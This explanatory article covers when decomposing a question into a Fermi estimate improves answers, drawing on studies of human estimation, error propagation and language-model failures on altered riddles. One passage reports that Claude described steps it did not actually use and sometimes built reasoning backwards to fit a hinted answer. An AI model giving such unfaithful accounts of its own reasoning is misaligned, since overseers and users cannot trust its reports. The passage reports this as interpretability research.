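# When an AI assistant should set aside its learned judgement and make an explicit rough estimate

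## What does it mean to set learned judgement aside and estimate explicitly?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until it predicts the next word well. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. When a user asks for the height of Mount Everest, the assistant normally gives a direct answer, which it produces from learned patterns without breaking the question into parts.

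To estimate explicitly, the model splits the unknown quantity into parts, gives each part a rough value and a range, and computes the answer from them. This split is called a decomposition, and the parts are usually factors to multiply. The result is known as a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of the first atomic bomb test from how scraps of paper scattered. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) defines a Fermi problem as a numerical question that the guesser has little background information about and answers by decomposition, using only what they already know. One of its examples is how many penguins would fit in a kitchen. A person can guess how many penguins fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, then multiply.

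### One question answered both ways

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) ask what the yearly circulation of a proposed new magazine on raising exotic animals would be. They expect most people to reply that they have no idea. But hardly anyone would put the number below 1,000 or above 100 million, so people know more than that reply suggests, though the two bounds still differ by a factor of 100,000.

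Suppose a model immediately replies "500,000 copies". (This figure and the factors below are invented.) The model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so the network must do whatever computation determines the first digit before writing it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this kind of hidden computation in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model computed a rough total along one internal path and the last digit along another. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it internally represented Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A direct answer can therefore involve steps that the reader doesn't see.

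An explicit estimate of the magazine's circulation might run as follows.

| Part | Illustrative value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the country | 130 million | 130,000,000 households |
| Share that keep an exotic animal | 1 in 100 | 1,300,000 households |
| Share of those that subscribe | 1 in 50 | 26,000 subscribers |
| Issues a year | 6 | 156,000 copies |

Writing out the estimate lets a reader dispute its assumptions, though it doesn't guarantee that 156,000 is closer to the truth than 500,000. A publisher who thinks 1 in 200 owners would subscribe can change that line and get 39,000 copies. The table also shows that "yearly circulation" could mean 26,000 copies of each issue or 156,000 copies over the year. A reader given only the answer 500,000 can't tell which the model meant.

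### Why written steps can change the answer

Writing steps down can help a model even though it receives no new data while it writes. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer an explanation based on what appears together in training text. For example, suppose a model is asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France give the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two well-documented links instead of one poorly documented link. In symbols, if A affects C only through B, then P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) P(B|A), where the sum is over the values of B.

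They proved, for a simplified case in which variables form a chain and training shows only neighbouring pairs, that going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than predicting the last variable directly. They then trained small models on artificial data with 100 linked variables. Written intermediate steps helped when the training samples covered small neighbourhoods of related variables, but brought no substantial gain when each sample showed nearly all the variables. Direct prediction was almost perfect for pairs that had often appeared together. Where it failed, the models tended to give the overall frequency of the target variable, regardless of what the question specified. A comparable failure on the magazine question would be to give the circulation of a typical magazine and ignore the exotic animals.

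The size of this advantage depends on how well a model can combine facts without writing out the steps. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on invented biographies. The models recalled single facts with about 97% accuracy but answered only about 1% of questions that joined two facts, unless training had included such combinations about the same people. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in much larger training runs, only models with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% on a two-step question about birth years, while most models stayed near random guessing.

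Commercial models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions right. Every model he tested was at or near chance on four steps, though models released since Gemini 3 Pro may do better. Greenblatt also found that models do better when they can look up several facts independently and add them than when each fact depends on the one before. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of two-fact sums right. The magazine estimate is closer to this easier task because its four factors don't have to be recalled in sequence. A strong model might therefore do part of the multiplication without writing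 it out, so writing it out would help less.

### Unfamiliar questions and missing data

A direct answer can be unreliable for two reasons. The question may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike those the model was trained on, so the patterns the model learned may not apply. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes such shifts for language models as changes of language, subject area or task, and notes that performance can fall abruptly when the shift is severe. The question may also be a sparse-data question, meaning that few or no relevant observations exist, even if its wording is ordinary.

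Suppose a user invents a unit, the "glim", equal to the height of an ordinary door, and asks for the length of the Nile in glims. This question is out-of-distribution because no training document contains the answer or anything quite like the question. The facts needed to answer it are well documented, though. The Nile is roughly 6,650 kilometres long and a door is about 2 metres high, so the Nile is about 3.3 million glims long. Asking how many dentists practised in Tashkent in 1931 is a sparse-data question, because questions of that form are common but very few documents are likely to contain this particular figure. A question can also be both, such as how many lawsuits a year a town of 10,000 people on Mars would produce. There are no records to consult, and few texts discuss civil litigation on another planet.

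The magazine example is similar to the Tashkent dentists example. Nobody has published the magazine, so no circulation figure exists, but business students often estimate the size of hypothetical markets.

Training data can be more or less sparse on a topic. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rare knowledge as regions of the training distribution with little empirical support, so rare knowledge is still inside the distribution. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured the effect of sparse data in small models whose entire initial training text is public. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on direct questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. When a search found no supporting document, a 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 0.8% of the questions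 in one set and 1.5% in another.

Showing that a question is out-of-distribution is harder. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true examples are difficult to define for models with such enormous training sets, and uses a toy case in which a model trained only on stories without typos is given stories with them. Commercial assistants' training data are usually secret, so we nearly always have to infer that a question is out-of-distribution for them.

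The distinction matters because decomposition helps in a different way in each case. It turns the Nile question into two familiar questions and a division. For the Tashkent dentists, the method of calculation is already clear, so decomposition helps only if the parts, such as the city's population and the number of dentists per head in Soviet cities, are better documented than the total. MacGregor and Armstrong state the general condition that the relative error on each part should be smaller than the error on the whole, and their experiments on people show what happens when this condition isn't met. For the lawsuits on Mars, the model must both find a workable breakdown and use litigation rates from Earth, which may not apply there.

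### What the model still relies on

A model still relies on its learned judgement when it makes an explicit estimate. The same model picks the factors, and the same parameters supply "1 in 50". If training made it misjudge how many people keep exotic animals, that error enters the estimate through the second row of the table.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measure how much carries over. They asked 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 529 estimation questions, prompted them to reason explicitly, and collected about 2.5 million answers. They then separated the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question, called item-level error, from the scatter among those answers. For the median model, the shared part made up about 91% of the variation in error, so asking such a model to reason through a question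 again mostly repeats the same mistake. The models were small by current standards and ran without extended thinking, so the exact share may not hold for the best assistants.

Setting learned judgement aside changes which learned knowledge the assistant uses. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the outputs of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answers to worked mathematical problems almost never did. The influential documents for those problems tended to show a procedure, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding a slope, and the same documents were influential for many problems of the same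 type. The study covered simple arithmetic and algebra, not rough estimates. If this pattern extends to explicit estimates, they rely on procedural knowledge for their structure and on remembered facts only for the separate values, where such facts are more likely to exist.

Estimating explicitly also lets people inspect the steps, though a model's stated steps may not be the ones that produced its answer. When a user asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but Anthropic had found the two parallel paths inside it. When given a hint about the answer to a harder problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted number. A model could likewise settle on 500,000 copies first and choose factors to match. Even then, a reader can usefully check each factor against outside evidence and redo the multiplication.

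### Likely guesses and specific guesses

An estimate made by any method has to balance being probably true against being specific enough to use. A range of 1,000 to 100 million copies is almost certainly right but nearly useless to a publisher, who could use a figure of 156,000 even though it is almost certainly not exactly right. Linnemann and Azhar treat all guessing as a trade-off between the probability that a guess is true, which they call its "accuracy", and its specificity, which rises as the guess rules out more of the possible answers.

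Linnemann and Azhar call a guess permissible if no other guess does better on one of two aims, being specific and being likely to be right, without doing worse on the other. They illustrate this with a race between five horses, in which the guesser gives Ajax a 40% chance of winning, Benji 30%, Cody 25%, Dusty 4% and Ember 1%. "Ajax" is permissible, and so is "Ajax or Benji", which is less specific but has a 70% chance of being right. "Benji or Cody" is not permissible, because it is only as specific as "Ajax or Benji" and has a 55% chance of being right. Five guesses are permissible, one for each number of horses named.

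Their account does not pick a single winner among the five. An earlier theory by the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern, which Linnemann and Azhar discuss, does so with a score: the probability of the guess multiplied by J^S. Here S is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, and J, a number of 1 or more, expresses how much the guesser values specificity. The race gives these scores:

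| Guess | Probability | S | Score, J = 2 | Score, J = 10 | Score, J = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.52 | **15.92** |
| Ajax or Benji | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.06 | **2.79** | 11.09 |
| Ajax, Benji or Cody | 0.95 | 0.4 | **1.25** | 2.39 | 5.99 |
| All but Ember | 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.57 | 2.49 |
| Any of the five | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns differ only in the value placed on specificity, not in the guesser's beliefs. As that value rises, the best guess narrows from three horses to two to one.

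Decomposition is supposed to improve the beliefs themselves, which is more valuable. Linnemann and Azhar illustrate this with the classic problem of estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago. At first a guesser might say "between 10 and 10,000". The guesser then assumes 3 million people, 4 to a household, a piano in 1 household in 50 and 3 tunings a year for each piano, which makes 45,000 tunings a year. A tuner who does 3 a day for 150 days a year completes 450, so the city needs about 100 tuners. The guesser may now feel able to say "between 50 and 200", a far more specific answer that they think is fairly likely to be true.

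A weakness of this standard of success is that both aims depend on the guesser's own probabilities, so someone who becomes more certain for bad reasons also appears to have improved. Only comparing the guesses with the true values can show whether this has happened.

### How to score an estimate

For quantities that range widely in size, the accuracy of a single-figure estimate is usually measured by its log error. This is found by dividing the estimate by the true value and taking the base-10 logarithm. If the magazine launches and sells 50,000 copies in its first year, the direct answer of 500,000 is ten times too high, a log error of 1, and the explicit estimate of 156,000 is about three times too high, a log error of 0.49. If it sells 500,000 copies instead, the direct answer has a log error of 0 and the explicit estimate has a log error of −0.51, which is negative because the estimate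 is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as right to the order of magnitude if it is within 0.5 of zero on this measure, or roughly a factor of three from the true value. They count it as catastrophic if it is more than 2 from zero, or off by a factor of more than 100.

A range adds a lower and an upper limit, with a stated chance that the truth lies between them. Suppose the share of households with exotic animals could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the subscription rate by a factor of 4 and the number of issues by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the low values gives about 8,700 copies, and multiplying the high values gives 2.8 million. If the errors are independent, all three factors are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once, so a 90% range can be narrower than this.

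A 90% range should miss the true value one time in ten, so a single miss proves little. Evaluators therefore look at coverage, the share of many stated ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% ranges for 20 questions and 12 of them contain the true value, its coverage is 60% and its ranges are too narrow. A model could get high coverage by always answering "between one and a trillion", so evaluators also have to consider how wide the ranges are.

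Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their estimates were to fall within 10% of the correct figure. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but 10.9% were.

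## When does breaking a question into parts improve the answer?

Each part of a decomposition has its own error, and multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors. The answer improves only if the errors are small enough and the parts aren't all overestimated or all underestimated.

### How errors combine in a product

Suppose a quantity Q is the product of k factors, X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₖ. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log error of Q is the sum of the factors' log errors, e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ. The variance of this sum, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

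Var(e) = Σ Var(eᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the second sum runs over every pair of factors. The covariance of a pair is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, zero if they are independent and negative if they tend to offset each other. If every factor has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes kσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* develops an expression of this kind for probability judgements, giving the random error of the final figure in terms of the component judgements.

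Suppose someone multiplies four quantities, each estimated to within a factor of 3 with 90% confidence. On a base-10 log scale, each range extends log 3, or 0.477, either side of the estimate. If the log errors follow a bell curve, the width of the product's 90% range is proportional to the square root of the variance. With independent errors, the product's range is √4 = 2 times as wide as each quantity's, so it extends 0.954 either side, which is a factor of 9. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the range is √10, or about 3.16, times as wide, and the product is accurate only to within a factor of about 32.

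| Correlation between each pair of errors | Multiplier | 90% range of the product, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.26 | 4 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 2.65 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 81 |

A direct guess that is good to within a factor of 20 is less accurate than the decomposition if the errors in the parts are independent, but more accurate if they correlate at 0.5. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.29, which few estimators could distinguish from zero in their own guesses.

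Errors can be correlated because the same wrong population figure enters two factors, or because a person guesses high on everything. A language model's errors may be correlated too, since it draws all its factors from one set of parameters. Overestimating a divisor lowers the result, so a shared tendency to guess high partly cancels out when one factor is divided by another.

One bad factor can also dominate the result. If three independent factors are accurate to within a factor of 1.5 and the fourth only to within a factor of 10, the product is accurate to within a factor of about 11, and better figures for the first three would barely narrow that. For the magazine estimate of 156,000 copies, if the factors have independent 90% ranges, the formula gives a factor of about 6 either way, or roughly 25,000 to 960,000 copies. That is much narrower than the range from multiplying all the extremes.

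Variance measures only scatter. When factors are multiplied, their systematic errors add up on the log scale, however many people answer. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. Four such factors would make it more than double the true value.

### Three conditions

MacGregor and Armstrong require the parts to have smaller relative errors than the target. They add that the target should be hard to estimate and that the parts' errors should not have strong positive correlations with one another.

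Breaking a question into parts can make the answer worse even when each part is easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose a person can guess a quantity directly to within a factor of 20, or multiply four estimates that are each good to within a factor of 10. Under the formula, the product is good only to within a factor of 100, even if the errors are independent. To beat the direct guess, each estimate must be good to within a factor of about 4.5 if the errors are independent, or about 2.6 if they correlate at 0.5.

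### The experiments of 1975 and 1988

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports a small study that was the first direct test of the method on quantities like these. Each of the 151 business students got three or five questions. Half of each class answered directly, and the other half answered smaller questions that led to the total by simple arithmetic. To work out how many packs of Polaroid colour film were used in the United States in 1970, the second group estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those families that had Polaroid cameras, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour.

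The error ratio measures accuracy by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and a ratio of 10 corresponds to a log error of 1 or −1. The table gives the median ratio for direct answers, then for decomposed ones.

| Quantity | True value | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
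| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Decomposition did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of decomposed answers. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of families, which students could already guess well. On the postcard question, even the decomposed answers were wrong by a factor of more than 100, probably because the last part, the number of cards each participant wrote by hand, was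 almost as hard to guess as the total.

Extra effort may explain some of the gain from decomposition. The experimenters told Group 3 to use the full 15 minutes, and its direct answers on tobacco were wrong by a factor of 9, compared with 103 in Group 1, which had no such instruction. Decomposition therefore had less error to reduce in Group 3. The groups also differed in the wording and order of the questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

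In 1988 MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar comparison on 16 problems, such as the value of the cars imported into the United States in a year. They too concluded that decomposition improves accuracy. MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalysed both studies to see which problems decomposition had helped. In the 1988 data, it cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six problems they selected because the true values had more than seven digits and people disagreed widely. It raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five problems with smaller values and closer agreement, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages. The other five problems were in neither set.

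The fall from 99.3 to 3.0 is larger than one person can expect. For the 1988 data, MacGregor and Armstrong averaged each group's estimates before comparing them with the truth, which cancelled out much of the scatter between individuals. For the 1975 data, they used individual errors, and the ratio fell from 18.0 to 5.7 on the three large and uncertain quantities and from 5.4 to 2.3 on the dropouts question.

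### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong then recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on 10 problems. They randomly assigned people to answer directly or through a decomposition. The true answers to four of the problems had at most four digits, and the other six had at least seven. The error ratios below are geometric means across individuals, a type of average suited to ratios. The last column divides one ratio by the other.

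| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed | Effect of decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times better |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times worse |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times worse |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times worse |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times better |
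| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times worse |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times better |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times better |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times better |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide a year | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times better |

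Breaking the question into parts clearly improved answers on four problems (the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat) and clearly worsened them on one (the immigrants). The differences on the other five problems were not statistically significant.

The immigrants problem failed two of the three conditions. People's estimates of each part were as widely scattered as their direct estimates of the total, and the errors in the parts were not independent. The true value was 2,800. The middle half of the direct answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the decomposed answers ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. The calculation used the population of the United States, which the experimenters had expected people to know, but the median guess was wrong by a factor of almost 2. Anyone using the method could look that number up, but it explains only a small part of an error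 by a factor of 47.

For six of the problems, MacGregor and Armstrong checked whether people agreed more closely on the parts than on the target. They did for the coin, the presidents and the wheat. Decomposition helped with the coin and the wheat but made little difference for the presidents, which people could already guess well. For *TV Guide*, the bank failures and the immigrants, people did not agree more closely on the parts, and decomposition increased the error each time. Comparing agreement on the parts with agreement on the target correctly predicts the direction of the effect for five of the six problems, while the size of the true value does so for four. Six problems are too few to establish a rule, but the error formula also gives a clear reason to expect this pattern.

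Before answering directly, people rated their knowledge of the topic from 1 to 10, but these ratings were less useful for predicting whether decomposition would help. The average was 2.24 for wheat production, where decomposition cut the error by a factor of nearly 7, and 2.15 for Argentine immigrants, where it increased the error almost tenfold. Such a rating can identify a target that is hard to estimate, but a person also needs to consider how well they know the parts.

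### When people agree on a wrong answer

The largest gain came from correcting a shared bias. The middle half of the direct answers about car accidents lay between 100,000 and about 1.5 million, but the true value was 24.1 million. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected something like this, because people without a feel for very large numbers may choose a smaller number that seems more reasonable. A misprint in the 1975 paper illustrates the problem. It gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

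The published error ratio of 1.86 for the decomposed accident estimates is probably too low. According to the same paper, a quarter of these estimates were below about 1.2 million and a quarter were above about 63 million. That spread implies an average ratio of at least 2.5, so one of the two results must be wrong. Even a ratio of 5 would be a great improvement on 93.

This problem also shows a weakness in the procedure that MacGregor and Armstrong recommend: it relies on agreement between estimates, and people can agree closely because they are all making the same mistake. The analyst first checks that the target is uncertain, then asks about 20 people for estimates to see whether the number is likely to be very large. If it is, the analyst compares how widely people disagree under each method and chooses direct estimates if those are closer together. The direct estimates of car accidents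 were closer together than the decomposed ones, so an analyst following the procedure would have rejected decomposition on the problem where it helped most.

Breaking a question into parts can replace one bias with another. The true value for men's trousers was 124 million pairs. At least three quarters of the direct estimates were too low, and the middle half ran from 1 million to 100 million. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 117 million to 3.4 billion, so nearly three quarters were too high. At least three quarters of the decomposed estimates for athletic shoes and wheat were also too high.

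If the two methods err in opposite directions, combining them should help. On a log scale, the midpoint of the middle half of estimates is about 10 million pairs of trousers for direct estimation and 630 million for decomposition. Their geometric mean is about 79 million, closer to the truth than either. For the car accidents, both midpoints are too low, so the same averaging would make the better estimate worse, lowering it from about 8.7 million to 1.8 million. In a later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor recommends aggregating several estimates where possible and suggests that they can come from different decompositions of the same problem.

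### How far the size of the number matters

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition helps with "extreme" values that people are uncertain about and is risky otherwise. They reported that it reduced the median error on the six large quantities by a factor of almost 20. They calculated this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other, which gives great weight to problems where the direct estimates were very far off. Dividing the ratios instead, as in the last column of the table, gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

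The result also depends on the definition of "extreme", which changed between the reanalysis and the new experiment. The reanalysis used more than seven digits, a cutoff chosen partly because it split the 1988 problems about evenly. The new experiment used seven digits or more, a change disclosed in a footnote. This affects only the area of the United States, which has exactly seven digits and produced one of the largest gains. Under the old definition, the median gain on large quantities falls from 19.78 to 7.38 on the experiment's measure, and from about fourfold to 1.7-fold if the error ratios are divided. The harm on small quantities almost disappears too, with the median increase in the error ratio falling from 4.58 to 0.12.

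The number of digits also depends on the unit. The area of the United States is about 3.5 million square miles, or 2.3 billion acres. The figure in acres has three more digits, but changing the unit doesn't change how much people know about the area. MacGregor and Armstrong recognised this problem but did not resolve it. A large number of digits is best treated as a rough sign that people have no feel for a quantity.

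### Who chooses the parts

In the 1975 and 1994 experiments, the people using decomposition were given the parts to estimate. For the 1975 study, two of the researchers and another professor wrote the decompositions, aiming for parts of roughly equal importance about which people had good general information. They didn't know the true answers, so they couldn't adjust the parts to fit them, but the students still had the benefit of an expert's breakdown. In a small side test, Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who made their own decompositions with 11 who received one. Those who made their own did worse on both questions, though the differences were not significant.

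Training may help. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) taught people to construct their own decompositions to check an answer they had been given. People learned to produce complete and useful decompositions, but wrong beliefs about the facts they used could seriously bias the result. Someone estimating alone can therefore choose the wrong parts as well as give them the wrong values.

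In the newest test, participants chose the parts themselves. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 240 people in Argentina, in online groups of four. Everyone first guessed alone. Half of the groups were then told to divide the problem into smaller estimates, and the other half were told to share their first guesses and combine them as they liked. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group could average its guesses or compare the tower to a building with 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each.

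Groups told to break questions into parts made modestly smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The main statistical test was significant, but the 95% interval for the size of the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.61, so it could be close to zero. The questions included how many kilograms of ice cream a person in Argentina eats in a year, so the benefit may not be limited to very large numbers.

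The same researchers also tested whether the method works for people on their own. Of another 160 participants, half broke questions into parts in groups and half did so alone. Those working alone improved more on the questions they worked through than on the others, but the groups improved even more. Group members more often wrote that a figure was too high or too low, and people whose conversations included more of these comments later made smaller errors. Splitting a problem exposes separate assumptions that other people can correct, but a person working alone doesn't get those corrections.

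Nobody in this experiment worked alone for the same length of time without decomposing, so extra thought could explain part of the individual gain. A commenter on the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* makes the same objection to the research in general. In an earlier experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, with 500 people, conversations that relied more on decomposition produced more accurate answers, but longer conversations did not do so significantly. This is some evidence that decomposition itself improves accuracy, at least in groups.

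### Does decomposition make people better calibrated?

In the 1994 experiment, decomposition improved calibration only by making people less confident. People who used it expected 32.6% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the true value, and 9.0% did, a gap of 23.6 percentage points. The gap for direct estimates was 28.0 points, even though slightly more of them were that close to the true value. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work of decomposition made the problems seem harder.

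Two 1993 studies examined decomposition in judgements that express uncertainty as well as a single figure. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin studied how it affects the accuracy and calibration of subjective probability distributions, which spread a person's belief over the possible values. They gave participants the population of the United States instead of asking them to guess it, and participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Hora, Dodd and Hora found decomposition more accurate than direct estimation for three quantities with at least eight digits, including the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii.

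A related method had little effect on the ranges people gave. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate properties of animals, such as lifespan and brain weight, and to give ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time. When everyone later estimated the same properties again, some first thought of two similar animals, estimated the properties for those animals and used the results to revise their answers. This method compares similar cases and doesn't multiply factors, so it tests only part of the idea behind decomposition.

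Averaging the first and second answers reduced the error by 2.6% to 3.9% for people using similar animals, and by about 1% or less when the researchers left out the people with the largest and smallest gains. The share of 90% ranges that contained the true value rose by less than two percentage points, and was only about a third under every strategy.

### Splitting a probability

Forecasters also sometimes estimate the chance of an event by listing the steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. Small errors in the same direction build up quickly. If an event needs seven steps that each have a 90% chance, its probability is 48%, but a forecaster who gives each step 80% gets 21%. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* cites earlier arguments that multiplying steps reliably makes events look too unlikely, and finds little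 experimental evidence for the method. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few controlled studies of decomposed forecasts and warned that unfamiliar parts or fatigue could make forecasts worse.

Another way to break up a question is to average over different circumstances. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of winning if its best player is fit and a 40% chance if not, and the player is equally likely to be fit or unfit. The team's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. If the forecaster wrongly puts the first figure at 90%, the answer rises by only 5 points, because that figure counts for half of the average.

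*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students judged conditional probabilities on 32 general-knowledge questions, and a formula combined these into final probabilities. The combined probabilities were more accurate than those judged directly, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The paper's explanation is that combining the judgements reduces random errors and makes the final probabilities less extreme.

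## What do language models do when a question does not fit a familiar pattern?

Language models often answer an unfamiliar question as if it were the familiar one it most resembles. For example, a well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. But a model may still answer that Friday is a horse, because the question resembles the riddle.

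### How a learned pattern misfires

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles in this way. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles involved looking for a trick. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

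Memorization explains part of this. In another test, each model was given the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked to continue it. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. None of the models used extended thinking, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the results apply to direct answers. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally.

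Thinking before answering helps models, but does not always prevent mistakes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that the best of 11 models were almost perfect on well-known puzzles but much worse on altered ones, and that prompting them to think reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a changed version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle in which a game-show contestant does best to switch doors. Several models still recommended switching in the changed version, where the contestant does best to keep the original door.

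A single detail can also trigger the wrong pattern. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares how distance affected seven models' probabilities of answering "walk" or "drive" for a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. In all seven models, the curves for the two trips had the same shape, with walking more likely the shorter the distance. A model that took account of the goal would favour driving to the car wash at any distance. Mentioning the car wash made walking less likely by a roughly constant amount, but six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres.

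Numbers in a question can lead a model to start calculating when the task itself is impossible. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were full of figures but asked for something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to carry out the task in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers. Explicit estimates carry the same risk, since a model could correctly calculate how many trips with the spoon would fill a bucket and miss that the spoon can't hold water.

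The models could often supply the relevant common sense when the researchers asked about it separately from the task. Changing the prompt also removed much of the problem without any retraining.

These percentages don't measure how often users would encounter such failures. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had got wrong. Similarly, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a set of simplified puzzles whose writers had to check that large models still gave the solution to the original puzzle.

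### The early evidence and the newer models

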